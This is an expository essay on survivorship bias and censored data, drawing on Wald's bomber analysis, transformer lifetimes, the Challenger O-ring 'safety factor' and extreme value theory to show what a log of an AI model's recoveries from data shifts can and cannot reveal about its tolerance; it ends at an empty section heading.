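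Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of the popular story about Wald and the bombers. In that story, officers wanted to armour the parts where returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to armour the engines instead. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis did later recall that the military was inclined to protect the most-hit parts. Wald's memoranda are mathematical and contain no such exchange, although he remarks that his results could guide the placing of armour.

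Wald assumed that the analyst knows how many planes took part in combat, N, and how many returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. Subtracting all the returning planes from N gives the number lost, but the analyst doesn't know how many hits each lost plane took.

Let aᵢ be the fraction of the N planes that returned with i hits, bᵢ the fraction that would have taken i hits if the bullets had been harmless dummies, and Qᵢ the probability that a plane survives i hits. Then aᵢ = bᵢQᵢ, which is the product f(s)R(s) again, with hits in place of severity. Wald assumed that only enemy fire brought planes down, so b₀ = a₀. Since the fractions bᵢ add up to 1,

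a₁/Q₁ + a₂/Q₂ + a₃/Q₃ + … = 1 − a₀.

This is one equation with several unknowns. Wald first solved it by assuming that every hit is equally dangerous, however many the plane has already taken, so that Qᵢ = qⁱ. In his first example, 400 planes set out and 20 were lost. Of the 380 that returned, 320 had no hits, 32 had one, 20 had two, four had three, two had four and two had five. The equation gives q = 0.851, so a single hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time.

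Without the total of 400, the 380 returning planes would fit any value of q. Each value implies a different number of planes sent out:

| Assumed chance of surviving a hit | Implied planes sent out | Implied planes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 380 | 0 |
| 0.851 | 400 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 592 | 212 |

The result also depends on the assumption that all hits are equally dangerous. Wald dropped that assumption in another example, where each hit lowers the chance of surviving the next by between 10% and 20%. The data then support only a range for each estimate. The chance of surviving one hit is between 0.844 and 0.974, and the chance of surviving five is between 0.094 and 0.149.

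Those ranges ignore chance variation, which Wald treated separately. For 500 planes with 25 losses, assuming every hit was equally dangerous, he estimated q = 0.850, with 95% confidence limits of 0.801 and 0.912.

Wald concluded that damage to returning planes is not enough to determine both where hits land and how dangerous they are. If all the hits on returning planes are in one area, the enemy may never have hit any other area, or every plane hit elsewhere may have gone down. To find out which parts were most vulnerable, Wald therefore took the distribution of hits as known, either from the way the guns scatter their fire or from an experiment with dummy bullets. In his worked example, he assumed that each part receives hits in proportion to its area.

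If q is the overall chance that a plane survives a hit, γ is a part's share of all hits, and δ is its share of the hits on returning planes, then the chance of surviving a hit on that part is q × δ/γ. In Wald's invented data, 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits between them, which gives q = 0.850.

| Part | Share of area (γ) | Share of hits on returning planes (δ) | Chance of surviving a hit |
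|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 0.269 | 0.193 | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 0.346 | 0.386 | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.85 |
| Other parts | 0.231 | 0.267 | 0.98 |

The engines make up 26.9% of the area but took only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, which suggests that planes hit in the engines often failed to return. This conclusion depends on the assumed γ. If only 19.3% of the enemy's hits had landed on the engines, the same damage would imply a 0.85 chance of surviving an engine hit, no worse than average.

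### Transformers installed before the records began

Engineers often face a less severe kind of truncation, in which the record misses early failures but includes later ones. Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009), in *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, analysed 710 high-voltage transformers belonging to an American energy company, 62 of which had failed. The company began keeping careful records in 1980, and the data run to March 2008. A transformer installed in 1960 appears in the data only if it was still working in 1980. The company has no information about those that failed earlier. Of the 710 transformers, 441 were installed before 1980 and were still working when the records began.

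To correct for this, Hong and colleagues condition on survival to 1980. With years in place of severity, let R(t) be the probability that a transformer lasts longer than t years and d(t) the density of lifetimes. If τ is a transformer's age in 1980, its contribution to the likelihood is one of these four expressions:

| Installed | Failed at age t | Still working at age c |
|---|---|---|
| After 1980 | d(t) | R(c) |
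| Before 1980 | d(t) / R(τ) | R(c) / R(τ) |

A transformer installed in 1960 and still working in 2008 contributes R(48)/R(20), the probability of reaching 48 years given that it reached 20. Without the correction, it would contribute R(48), as if the analyst had chosen it in 1960 without knowing whether it would last.

The same principle applies whenever a case must survive to enter the data. *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020) uses it for Italian records of people aged 105 or more, and *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) uses it for hard drives already in use when observation began.

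Emura and Shiu (2014), in *Estimation and model selection for left-truncated and right-censored lifetime data*, give a formula that makes the effect of the correction easy to see. If lifetimes are exponential, then

average lifetime = (total age reached − total age at the start of the records) / number of failures.

Suppose a company began watching ten 20-year-old transformers in 1980, and two failed at the end of ten years. The formula gives (300 − 200)/2 = 50 years. An analyst who forgot the subtraction would get 150 years, because they would count 200 years of service during which no failure could have entered the record. *Left-truncated discrete lifespans* (2024) notes that researchers call this error immortal time bias.

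Syan and Ramsoobag (2018), in *A Differential Evolution Optimization Approach for Parameters Estimation*, measured the error by simulating Weibull lifetimes with shape β = 2.5 and scale η = 2,500 hours, then deleting up to half of them, starting with the earliest failures. The ordinary likelihood overestimated both parameters, and the estimated lifetimes grew longer as they deleted more. Estimates from the corrected likelihood stayed close to the true values. In samples of 100 with truncation and censoring both at 50%, the mean squared error was 12,599 for the ordinary likelihood, which ignored both problems, and 6.00 for the corrected one. If severity replaced hours, the same overestimates would make a model appear more tolerant and less variable than it is.

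The correction removes a bias but cannot restore the lost information. In the study by Hong and colleagues, one manufacturer's group had 28 transformers, 27 of them installed before 1980. The corrected likelihood gave β = 0.51, which would mean that these transformers became less likely to fail as they aged. This contradicts engineers' knowledge that the paper insulation inside transformers decays over time. Hong and colleagues attributed this result to the extremely heavy truncation and left the group out when fitting their models.

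Seven transformers had failed within five years of installation, apparently from manufacturing defects. Hong and colleagues treated them as censored at the time of failure, so each one counted as having lasted at least that long. This is reasonable for predicting wear if no defective units remain, as they assumed. An AI operator who set aside a model's failures as one-off defects would need similar grounds for believing those defects were gone.

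The correction works for the transformers because the company kept watching each one after it entered the record. If a transformer had to last 20 years to enter, the company could then watch for its failure for up to 28 more. The operator's log has no such follow-up period. An exposure at severity s enters the log only if the model recovers, and the entry records only that recovery. The correction therefore divides each factor of the earlier likelihood, R(s), by the probability of entering the log, which is also R(s), so every factor becomes 1. The corrected likelihood is the same for every recovery curve that allows recovery at the logged severities.

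When shifts build up gradually, an operator could collect data more like the company's by logging from the point where a shift passes severity 2 until the model fails or the shift stops growing. A model that lasts to severity 5 would then contribute R(5)/R(2). The operator would still learn nothing from this log about failures below severity 2.

### What restores the missing information

The likelihood of the 300 logged severities, given that they reached the log, is

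L = [f(s₁)R(s₁)/p] × [f(s₂)R(s₂)/p] × … × [f(s₃₀₀)R(s₃₀₀)/p].

To separate f from R, the operator needs information from outside the log, such as a count of all exposures, the distribution of their severities, or a sample of the failures. We can see what each would add from the case in which 34 shifts fell between severity 4 and 5 and 30 were at severity 5. If the model recovered from everything milder, there were 344 exposures and 44 failures. We ignore chance variation for now.

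A count of all exposures, N, would rule out a recovery curve close to 1 everywhere. The probability that exactly 300 of the N exposures reached the log is proportional to p³⁰⁰(1 − p)^(N − 300). Multiplying L by this cancels every p in the denominators and leaves one factor of 1 − p for each lost exposure. Those factors are tiny if the curve is close to 1 everywhere. With N = 344, the overall recovery rate is 300/344, or 87%.

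The count does not show which severities caused the failures. R(5) would be 3/47, or 0.06, if all 44 were at severity 5, and 1 if none were. Wald used a similar worst case when he did not know where hits landed. He attributed every loss to the part he was studying, which gave a lower bound on the chance of surviving a hit there.

The operator can count future failures by having the software write an entry when a shift begins, before anyone knows the outcome. Every unfinished entry is then treated as a failure, just as Wald assumed that every missing plane was shot down. This overstates the failures if entries also go unfinished for other reasons, such as a full disk.

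**A known distribution of exposures.** If the operator knows f, rearranging the formula for g gives

R(s) = p × g(s)/f(s).

This requires measuring severity in a way that does not depend on the model's survival, such as from the incoming data before they reach the model. In the example, shifts at severity 5 make up 8.7% of exposures but 1% of log entries, while those below 4 make up 81.4% of exposures and 93.3% of entries. The model recovers a tenth as often at severity 5 as it does below 4. Since the recovery rate below 4 cannot exceed 1, R(5) is at most 0.10, and the operator can calculate this bound without knowing p.

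If the operator also knows that the model always recovers from mild shifts, p can be calculated and R(5) is exactly 0.10. Wald used the same approach when he did not know how often the enemy fired each type of gun. Hits on a part known to be invulnerable never bring down a plane, so hits on other parts can be compared with them.

In the exponential example, if the operator knows that f has rate 1, the same formula gives R(s) = 2p × e^(−s). At severity 0 this equals 2p, so p cannot exceed 1/2, and at least half of the exposures must have failed.

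Knowing f can even provide evidence about severity 7. If the incoming data had also included four shifts of that severity, their absence from the log would mean the model failed all four times. Applying the success-run calculation to these failures would then give an upper bound of 0.53 on R(7), with 95% confidence.

**A sample of failures.** Suppose staff reconstruct some of the crashed sessions, chosen at random, and measure the severity of the shift behind each one. These severities have density

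h(s) = f(s)(1 − R(s)) / (1 − p),

and each sampled failure multiplies the likelihood by h at its severity. Dividing g by h removes the unknown f:

R(s)/(1 − R(s)) = [p/(1 − p)] × g(s)/h(s).

The left side is the odds of recovery. Without p, we can tell from the sample only how these odds change with severity. In the example, 17 of the 44 failures were between severity 4 and 5, and the other 27 were at severity 5, so the odds of recovery at severity 5 are a ninth of those between 4 and 5. If we also know the number of exposures, we can calculate p and get R(5) = 0.10.

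| What the operator learns | What it shows about R(5) in the example |
|---|---|
| Count of exposures | Between 0.06 and 1 |
| Distribution of exposures | At most 0.10 |
| Random sample of failures | Odds of recovery are a ninth of those between severity 4 and 5 |
| Count and distribution | 0.10 |
| Count and random sample | 0.10 |

The sample of failures has to be random. If staff investigate only the crashes that drew complaints, and severe shifts draw more complaints, h will contain too many severe failures and the estimate of R(5) will be too low. If staff know what fraction of failures they retrieved, they don't need a separate count. For example, if they choose one failure in ten at random, they can count each one as ten.

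Even with the failures back in the record, the small sample leaves the estimate uncertain. Three recoveries in 30 exposures give a 95% confidence interval for R(5) of roughly 0.02 to 0.27, which is entirely below the bound of 0.368 from the three recoveries alone.

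## Does surviving with damage show a safety margin?

A log of recoveries can also record how hard each one was. Suppose the operator's software measured how far performance dropped before the model recovered, on a scale from 0 (no drop) to 1 (a drop too deep to recover from). In the worst of the three shifts at severity 5, the drop reached 1/3. That doesn't by itself show that the model could have withstood three times as much shift.

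That conclusion depends on how the drop grows with severity. If the drop is proportional to sᵏ, it reaches 1 at

T = 5 × 3^(1/k).

With k = 1, T is 15. With k = 2, it is 8.7. With k = 4, it is 6.6, so the model would fail at the severity of 7 that the operator expects. One measurement of damage cannot determine k. The formula also assumes that shifts of equal severity do equal damage.

### A safety factor of three

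NASA officials reasoned in a similar way about rubber seals on the Space Shuttle. Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but inspectors found one eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches after the second flight, in November 1981, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986). Other rings eroded on later flights. On 28 January 1986, a booster joint leaked during the launch of Challenger, destroying the shuttle and killing its crew of seven.

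In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials had justified flying. On a flight a year earlier, erosion had reached a third of a ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

Feynman objected that this misused the term. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks under the expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through. Erosion likewise showed that the joint was not working as designed. It varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and because nobody understood why, officials had no reason to assume that the next erosion would be less than three times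 as deep as the last.

The cutting experiment roughly measured the ring's capacity. Officials did not know the load, meaning how deep the next erosion would go, and had substituted a value from a past flight.

The margin depended on which values were used. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the Presidential Commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". A questioner pointed out that NASA's flight reviews had relied on a margin of about 5%.

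| Erosion used as the load | Depth used as the capacity | Capacity ÷ load |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the radius, seen a year before the accident | One radius, at which a cut ring failed | 3 |
| 0.053 inches, the worst seen in a joint between segments | 0.125 inches, at which a cut ring still sealed | 2.4 |
| 0.090 inches, the predicted maximum | 0.095 inches, at which a ring still sealed | 1.06 |

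The first two ratios are based on erosion already seen, as if it were the worst that could happen. An operator who expected severity 7 but calculated the margin at severity 5 would make the same mistake.

### The erosion model

The predicted maximum came from a mathematical model. Feynman explains that the first part of such a model, which calculated the heat where a jet of gas struck the ring, used reasonable physics. The second part converted heat into depth of erosion with a formula fitted to data on a similar material:

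depth = c × heat^0.58.

The 0.58 was the slope of a straight line through the data on a logarithmic plot. Adjusting some other numbers made the model match the erosion seen in flight, to a depth of a third of the radius.

The scatter in the erosion data is larger than the safety factor of three. Some data points were at twice the depth given by the curve and others at half, so two rings exposed to the same heat could differ in depth by a factor of four. If the scatter is ignored, the formula makes the margin look even larger than three, because the heat would have to increase by a factor of 3^(1/0.58), or about 6.6, for erosion to become three times as deep.

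The formula's agreement with past erosion did not show that it would hold at greater depths. The heat was also hard to predict, because the strength of the gas jet depended on holes that formed in the putty. Gas sometimes blew past a ring, so a seal could fail without eroding all the way through, and a formula for erosion depth could not give the probability of that kind of failure.

A flight in April 1985 had already exposed this problem. Engineers took apart one of the joints connecting a booster to its nozzle and found that the first of the joint's two rings had eroded by 0.171 inches. The predicted maximum was 0.090 inches, later revised to 0.070. The second ring eroded by 0.032 inches but held. Mulloy explained to the Presidential Commission that the 0.090-inch maximum applied only if the first ring sealed, and on this flight it never had.

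Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this result should also have cast doubt on the predictions for the joints between segments. Mulloy replied that engineers had identified the cause. Before launch, technicians tested each joint for leaks with compressed air, and at the pressure they had used, the putty could hide a ring that couldn't seal. A higher pressure would reveal the fault. This was a better argument than the safety factor, because Mulloy could give a cause and a way to check for it. But the higher pressure made more holes in the putty. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with damage to their rings rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

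### What the undamaged flights showed

The forecast for Challenger's launch was 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for waiting until the temperature reached at least 53°F. The discussion turned to seven earlier flights on which rings in the joints between booster segments had shown damage.

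*Challenger*, a university teaching sheet by Cherry, reprints a plot of these flights from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The points form a U shape, with three damaged rings at 53°F, two at 75°F and one on each flight in between. Participants concluded that the flight record gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry suggests that they might have seen the pattern if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two.

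The plot left out the flights without damage. The Presidential Commission included them and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those 20 flights sank before anyone could inspect them, so the second figure should be three of 19. If temperature had no effect, the chance of the seven damaged flights including the four coldest of the 23 inspected would be about 1 in 250.

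As with the operator's missing failures, the absent cases changed the conclusion, although here they were the successes.

A laboratory test also gave Thiokol a physical reason to expect worse sealing in the cold. In 1985, Thiokol's engineers squeezed a ring between two plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as a joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

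### Predicting damage at 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used logistic regression to estimate how the chance of a catastrophic joint failure changed with temperature. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced that lower bound to 2%.

A separate analysis of the same 23 flights shows how much of such a prediction depends on extrapolation. It is in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). For the leak-test pressure used on recent flights, the chance p that the first ring in a joint would erode at temperature t was

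ln(p / (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t.

The estimated probability that a joint erodes is 0.33 at 53°F, which matches the coldest flight, where two of the six joints eroded. At 31°F the estimate is 0.95, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.0. Even at 0.5, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the six joints erodes, if the joints behave independently.

The interval covers uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but it is valid only if the formula still holds 22 degrees below the coldest flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation" and argue that logistic regression is unsuited to predictions outside the observed range. They propose a Bayesian model in which experts state how strong they believe the temperature effect is. This makes the assumption explicit, but the flight data still cannot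 test it.

Erosion is also different from failure. In *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, Dixon fits a curve to whole flights instead of single joints and estimates a 94% chance of a seal failing at 53°F, the temperature Thiokol's engineers were prepared to accept. But the curve is based on data about damage, and the shuttle launched at 53°F returned safely.

To get from damage to the loss of a shuttle, the audit committee multiplied the probabilities of successive steps:

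| Step | Probability at 31°F | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First ring erodes | 0.95 | Extrapolated curve |
| Gas blows past it | 0.29 | 7 of 24 eroded rings |
| Second ring erodes | 0.29 | 2 of 7 such cases |
| Second ring fails | Unknown | No failures before Challenger |

The committee left the last probability as an unknown. If it was 0.25, the chance of losing at least one of the six joints was about 11%. The only direct flight evidence was that two second rings had eroded and both had held. By the success-run bound, that rules out only probabilities above 0.78, at which the chance of losing a joint would be 32%. Engineers could learn a good deal from the damaged flights about how often damage would occur, but very little about whether a damaged joint would hold.

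### Cracked turbine blades

Feynman found similar reasoning in the certification of the shuttle's main engines, whose fuel pumps contained turbine blades that tended to crack. NASA had begun with a rule used by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A part could be certified for a given running time only if two samples each ran for twice that time without failing, and a crack counted as a failure.

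Inspectors found the earliest crack at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power time, and NASA then made that the limit for these blades. Defenders of the limit argued that it was more cautious than the rule, which would have allowed 1,900 seconds because one turbine had run for 3,800 without cracks.

Feynman pointed out that two other turbines had 17 cracked blades between them after running for at least 3,800 seconds. The new limit also equaled a running time at which engineers had already found a crack, though the rule required half that time. The crack may have formed well before they saw it, because the previous inspection had been at 1,100 seconds. Half of that would have given a limit of 550 seconds. Later experiments did find cracks at 1,150 seconds.

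Officials then proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by this definition no engine had failed. An operator could similarly reclassify failures as recoveries by relaxing the standard for acceptable behaviour after seeing the results.

### When damage does support a margin

A serious argument for the new definition was that a crack takes time to grow before a blade breaks. If inspectors check every blade and replace the cracked ones, the remaining blades may last long enough for a safe mission. Feynman accepted that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades broke.

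This is the reasoning behind damage-tolerant design, in which engineers assume that parts will crack and arrange to find the cracks in time. To do so, they need to know how fast cracks grow. A common formula for metals under repeated loading is Paris's law,

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ.

Here a is the length of the crack, N is the number of loading cycles, and ΔK is the range of stress intensity at the crack's tip, which in simple cases is proportional to the applied stress times √a. Engineers measure C and m in laboratory tests of the metal. For many metals, m is between about 2 and 4.

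If m is 4 and the load is constant, growth per cycle is proportional to a². The number of cycles left before a crack reaches the critical length a꜀ is then proportional to 1/a − 1/a꜀. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack of 1 mm, and a part breaks when the crack reaches 9 mm. If growth from 1 mm to 9 mm takes 8,000 cycles, a crack of 3 mm has only 2,000 left. It is a third of the critical length, but three-quarters of the cycles have passed. Inspecting every 2,000 cycles gives at least three chances to find the crack before the part breaks.

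The margin in this example is a number of cycles, which engineers can calculate from the measured growth rate. Each crack that doesn't cause a failure can add evidence, since inspectors can compare its growth with the prediction. Feynman reports that the FAA was considering rules that would count this extra time, but only with careful analysis, established models, thoroughly tested materials and conditions within past experience. He judged that the shuttle's main engine met none of these requirements.

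Engineers can still combine the two kinds of evidence when knowledge is limited. *An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* starts with a physical model of how a part fails, uses it to calculate a range of possible failure probabilities, and updates that range with the results of tests and flights.

The seals did not fit this pattern. A crack keeps growing in the same blade, but seal erosion on each launch depended on new holes in the putty, so one shallow groove did not show how deep the next would be. The operator can investigate whether a model is more like the blades or the seals by running the test to failure on several copies of it and comparing the drops. If the drops at each severity are similar and follow a stable curve up to failure, a drop of 1/3 at severity 5 is useful evidence of a margin. If repeated shifts of severity 5 cause drops ranging from 0.1 to 0.4, the factor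 of three is no better evidence of a margin than it was for the seals.

### Reading near misses as successes

The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol accepted growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time". Once a shuttle had returned with O-ring erosion, flight reviewers treated further erosion as within past experience and often dismissed it as acceptable.

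Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied this tendency experimentally in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In one study, people rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In another, students made daily operating decisions for a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. All of them saw data on failures, but those who also read about earlier near misses took more risk because they felt safer.

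How people interpret a near miss also affects how they judge future danger. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who found that people underestimated subsequent danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, reports that the reassuring interpretation is much more common.

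Near misses should often be alarming. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Feynman noted that if the managers had been right, a long series of flights should have gone perfectly. Even though the shuttles came back, their frequent trouble was evidence for the engineers' estimate.

The same applies to the operator's log. Suppose a robust model has a deep drop in 1% of shifts at severity 5 and recovers from 95% of those drops, while a fragile model has a deep drop in 20% of such shifts and recovers from half of them. Both always recover from shallower drops. If the log records only that the model recovered, the odds that it is fragile fall by about 10%. Those odds rise more than tenfold if the log records that the model recovered from a deep drop.

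## Can extreme value theory reach beyond the largest shift observed?

The operator's log contains no shift as severe as 7 and no drop in performance deep enough to count as a failure. Extreme value theory uses the largest observed values to estimate how likely even larger ones are. The operator could apply it to the severity of shifts, to a measure of how close the model came to failing, or to tolerance itself. From a log without failures, it can forecast severity and sometimes the chance of failure, but it cannot estimate tolerance.

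### Block maxima and threshold exceedances

An analyst can divide a record into blocks of equal length, such as years, and keep only the largest value M from each. If the blocks are long enough, these maxima approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution,

P(M ≤ x) = exp(−[1 + γ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/γ)).

The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and γ is the extreme value index.

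Alternatively, the analyst can keep every value above a high threshold u. How far these values exceed the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution. For severities, this means

P(S > s | S > u) ≈ [1 + γ(s − u)/σ]^(−1/γ).

The scale σ has a different value here, but γ is the same in both formulas. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy, and very large values remain fairly likely. If γ is 0, the tail is light, and the formula becomes exp(−(s − u)/σ). If γ is negative, the tail ends at an upper limit, u − σ/γ, beyond which the formula gives a probability of zero. (The value of γ also depends on the severity scale, since taking logarithms can make a heavy tail light.)

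Thresholds often use a short record better than block maxima do. Dividing the operator's 300 shifts into ten blocks of 30 would leave ten maxima, while a threshold of 4 leaves 20 values.

To find the severity that shifts exceed once in N exposures, let ζ be the share of exposures above the threshold. The chance that any one exposure exceeds s is ζ times the generalized Pareto probability. Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for s gives the formula for extreme quantiles,

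s(N) = u + (σ/γ) × [(Nζ)^γ − 1],

or u + σ ln(Nζ) if γ is 0.

Engelke and colleagues compare the theorem behind these formulas to the central limit theorem. Most familiar distributions have tails that approach the generalized Pareto form as the threshold rises, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. But the theorem describes a limit, and an analyst has to stop at some threshold. Extrapolating beyond the data assumes that the tail keeps the same form there, with the same σ and γ. Raising the threshold makes this assumption more plausible but leaves fewer values for estimating σ and γ.

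The assumption can fail without any sign of it in the record. Suppose ordinary shifts have a light tail, but one exposure in 5,000 comes from a separate cause, such as a corrupted data feed, and has a severity of about 8. A log of 300 exposures has a 94% chance of including none of these. The formula would then fit the log well but greatly underestimate the chance of a shift near 8.

### A worked example

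Take a second model, working in a milder setting than the operator's. Of its exposures, 5% have a severity above 3, and the scale σ above that threshold is 0.5. In 10,000 exposures, we expect 500 above the threshold, so Nζ is 500. For γ = 0.2, the severity exceeded once in 10,000 exposures is

3 + (0.5/0.2) × (500^0.2 − 1) = 3 + 2.5 × 2.47 = 9.2.

The table compares this with two other values of γ.

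| γ | Exceeded once in 300 exposures | Exceeded once in 10,000 | Upper limit | Chance that one exposure exceeds 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.4 | 6.1 | None | 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 9.2 | None | 1 in 2,400 |

The three tails differ by less than 1 in the severity that a log of 300 exposures would typically reach. They differ by more than 4 in the severity expected to be reached once in 10,000 exposures, and severity 7 is possible under some of them but not all.

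A short log has too few large values to distinguish these tails. When k values lie above the threshold, the usual maximum likelihood estimate of γ has a standard error of about (1 + γ)/√k. A log of 300 exposures would have about 15 values above the threshold, so the standard error would be about 0.26 when γ is 0, and a 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 400 values above the threshold, or about 8,000 exposures.

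### Forecasting the severity of shifts

Applying the theory to severity doesn't require any failures, because the operator can measure the size of a shift whether or not the model recovers. The operator's own log has 20 shifts of severity 4 or more. Suppose the scale above 4 is again 0.5.

| γ | Expected shifts at 5 or above in the log | Chance that one exposure exceeds 7 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
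| 0 | 2.7 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 1 in 770 |

The log contains three shifts at severity 5, which is compatible with every row.

These forecasts assume that future shifts will come from the same distribution as past ones, whereas the operator expects conditions to get worse. An analyst can let μ or σ change with some measured cause, but then has to forecast that cause too. The forecasts also require a log of every exposure. If the log lists only recoveries, the fitted tail describes only the severities the model survived. In the earlier exponential example, where half of all exposures went missing, the severity exceeded once in 10,000 exposures was 9.2, but a forecast from the recorded recoveries would put it at 4.6.

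Even a perfect forecast of severity leaves R(7) unknown.

### Measuring closeness to failure

Extreme value theory can estimate the chance of failure even when the log contains no failures, if the operator has a continuous measure of how close the model came to failing and knows the value at which it fails. The drop in performance is such a measure, provided that 1 is the drop beyond which the model cannot recover. The operator fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest drops and uses it to calculate the chance of a drop greater than 1.

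Suppose 5% of drops are deeper than 0.2 and the scale above that threshold is 0.1. The boundary at 1 is then 0.8 above the threshold, which is eight times the scale. Severity 7 was also eight times the scale above its threshold in the worked example, so the chances are the same here. The model fails on one exposure in 2,400 if γ is 0.2 and one in 60,000 if γ is 0. If γ is −0.2, it never fails, because the fitted drops stop at 0.7.

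A log of drops is more informative than a count of recoveries. By the success-run bound, 300 recoveries can only rule out failure rates above 1%, because the bound treats every recovery the same, however narrow. The log also distinguishes a model whose drops often reached 0.6 from one whose drops never exceeded 0.1.

The estimate is reliable only if the same mechanism operates all the way to the boundary. Even a perfect forecast of O-ring erosion would have missed failures caused by gas blowing past a ring. An AI system could break this assumption in either direction. An automatic restart at a drop of 0.5 might prevent most deeper drops. A model that retrains on its own outputs might recover easily from a drop of 0.4 but get steadily worse after one of 0.6, because the bad outputs become its training data.

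The result also depends on the mix of shifts in the log. To estimate R(7), the operator would have to model how the distribution of drops changes with severity and extend that relation from severity 5 to 7, which is a second extrapolation.

### Why tolerance needs failures

Fitting a tail to the severities of the recoveries as if they were values of T is a mistake. Einmahl, Fils-Villetard and Guillou (2008) show why in *Statistics of extremes under random censoring*. They study records in which some of the largest values are right-censored, such as the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends.

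Suppose a test raises the severity of a shift until the model fails, at its tolerance T, or the test reaches its planned maximum, S. The record contains the smaller of T and S and a label showing which one it is. Assume that T and S are independent and both have heavy tails, with indices γₜ and γₛ.

A recorded value exceeds z only if T and S both exceed z, so its probability is P(T > z) × P(S > z). For large z, these two factors shrink roughly as z^(−1/γₜ) and z^(−1/γₛ). Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the index γ of the recorded values satisfies

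1/γ = 1/γₜ + 1/γₛ.

An analyst who ignores the censoring will estimate γ, which is always smaller than γₜ. If γₜ is 0.5 and γₛ is 0.25, the recorded values have an index of 0.17, and more data will bring the estimate closer to 0.17 rather than 0.5.

To correct this, Einmahl and colleagues use the share of uncensored values among the k largest in the record. Here these are the tests that ended in failure, where T was seen. As the record grows, that share approaches

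p = γₛ / (γₜ + γₛ),

and γ/p is exactly γₜ. In the example, p is 1/3, and 0.17 divided by 1/3 gives 0.5. The corrected estimate is therefore the ordinary estimate divided by the observed share of failures.

That share is zero in a log that contains only recoveries. Every recorded value is a severity, so the ordinary estimate describes only the tail of S, and the correction divides that estimate by zero. Necir, Guesmia and Meraghni (2026) note in *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* that the corrected ratio is defined only when the share is above zero, and that the analyst may otherwise assign it any value.

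No other method can estimate γₜ from a log without failures, because the likelihood of such a log does not depend on R beyond severity 5. For example, Bladt and Rodionov (2023), in *Censored Extreme Value Estimation*, avoid the division by giving each uncensored value a weight that makes up for the censored ones, and their method covers heavy, light and bounded tails. But censored values get a weight of zero. In a log without failures every value is censored, so the estimate of γₜ is zero whatever severities the log contains.

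The number of failures also determines how precise the estimate is. The corrected version of the Hill estimator, a common estimator for heavy tails, has a relative standard error of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures among the k largest values. This error is about 25% with 16 failures and 50% with four. Adding recoveries without adding failures does not reduce this error.

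Einmahl and colleagues also assume that the record gives the exact value of T whenever the model fails. This holds for a test that raises the severity gradually. In the operator's log of separate shifts, a failure would give only an upper limit on T, so even a log with many failures would need a different method.

### Survival with AIDS

Einmahl and colleagues apply their correction to 2,754 men diagnosed with AIDS in Australia before July 1991, of whom 1,708 (62%) had died. Among those with the longest recorded times, only about 28% had died. The median survival time was 1.3 years. The correction raises the index from about 0.04 to 0.14. It also raises the estimate of the survival time that one man in a thousand exceeds by roughly ten years, to about 25 years.

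Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, so nobody in the data could have lived anywhere near 25 years after diagnosis. The data support a correction for patients who were still alive, but the 25-year figure depends on the tail keeping the same form far beyond the longest follow-up.

### What newer methods for heavy censoring achieve

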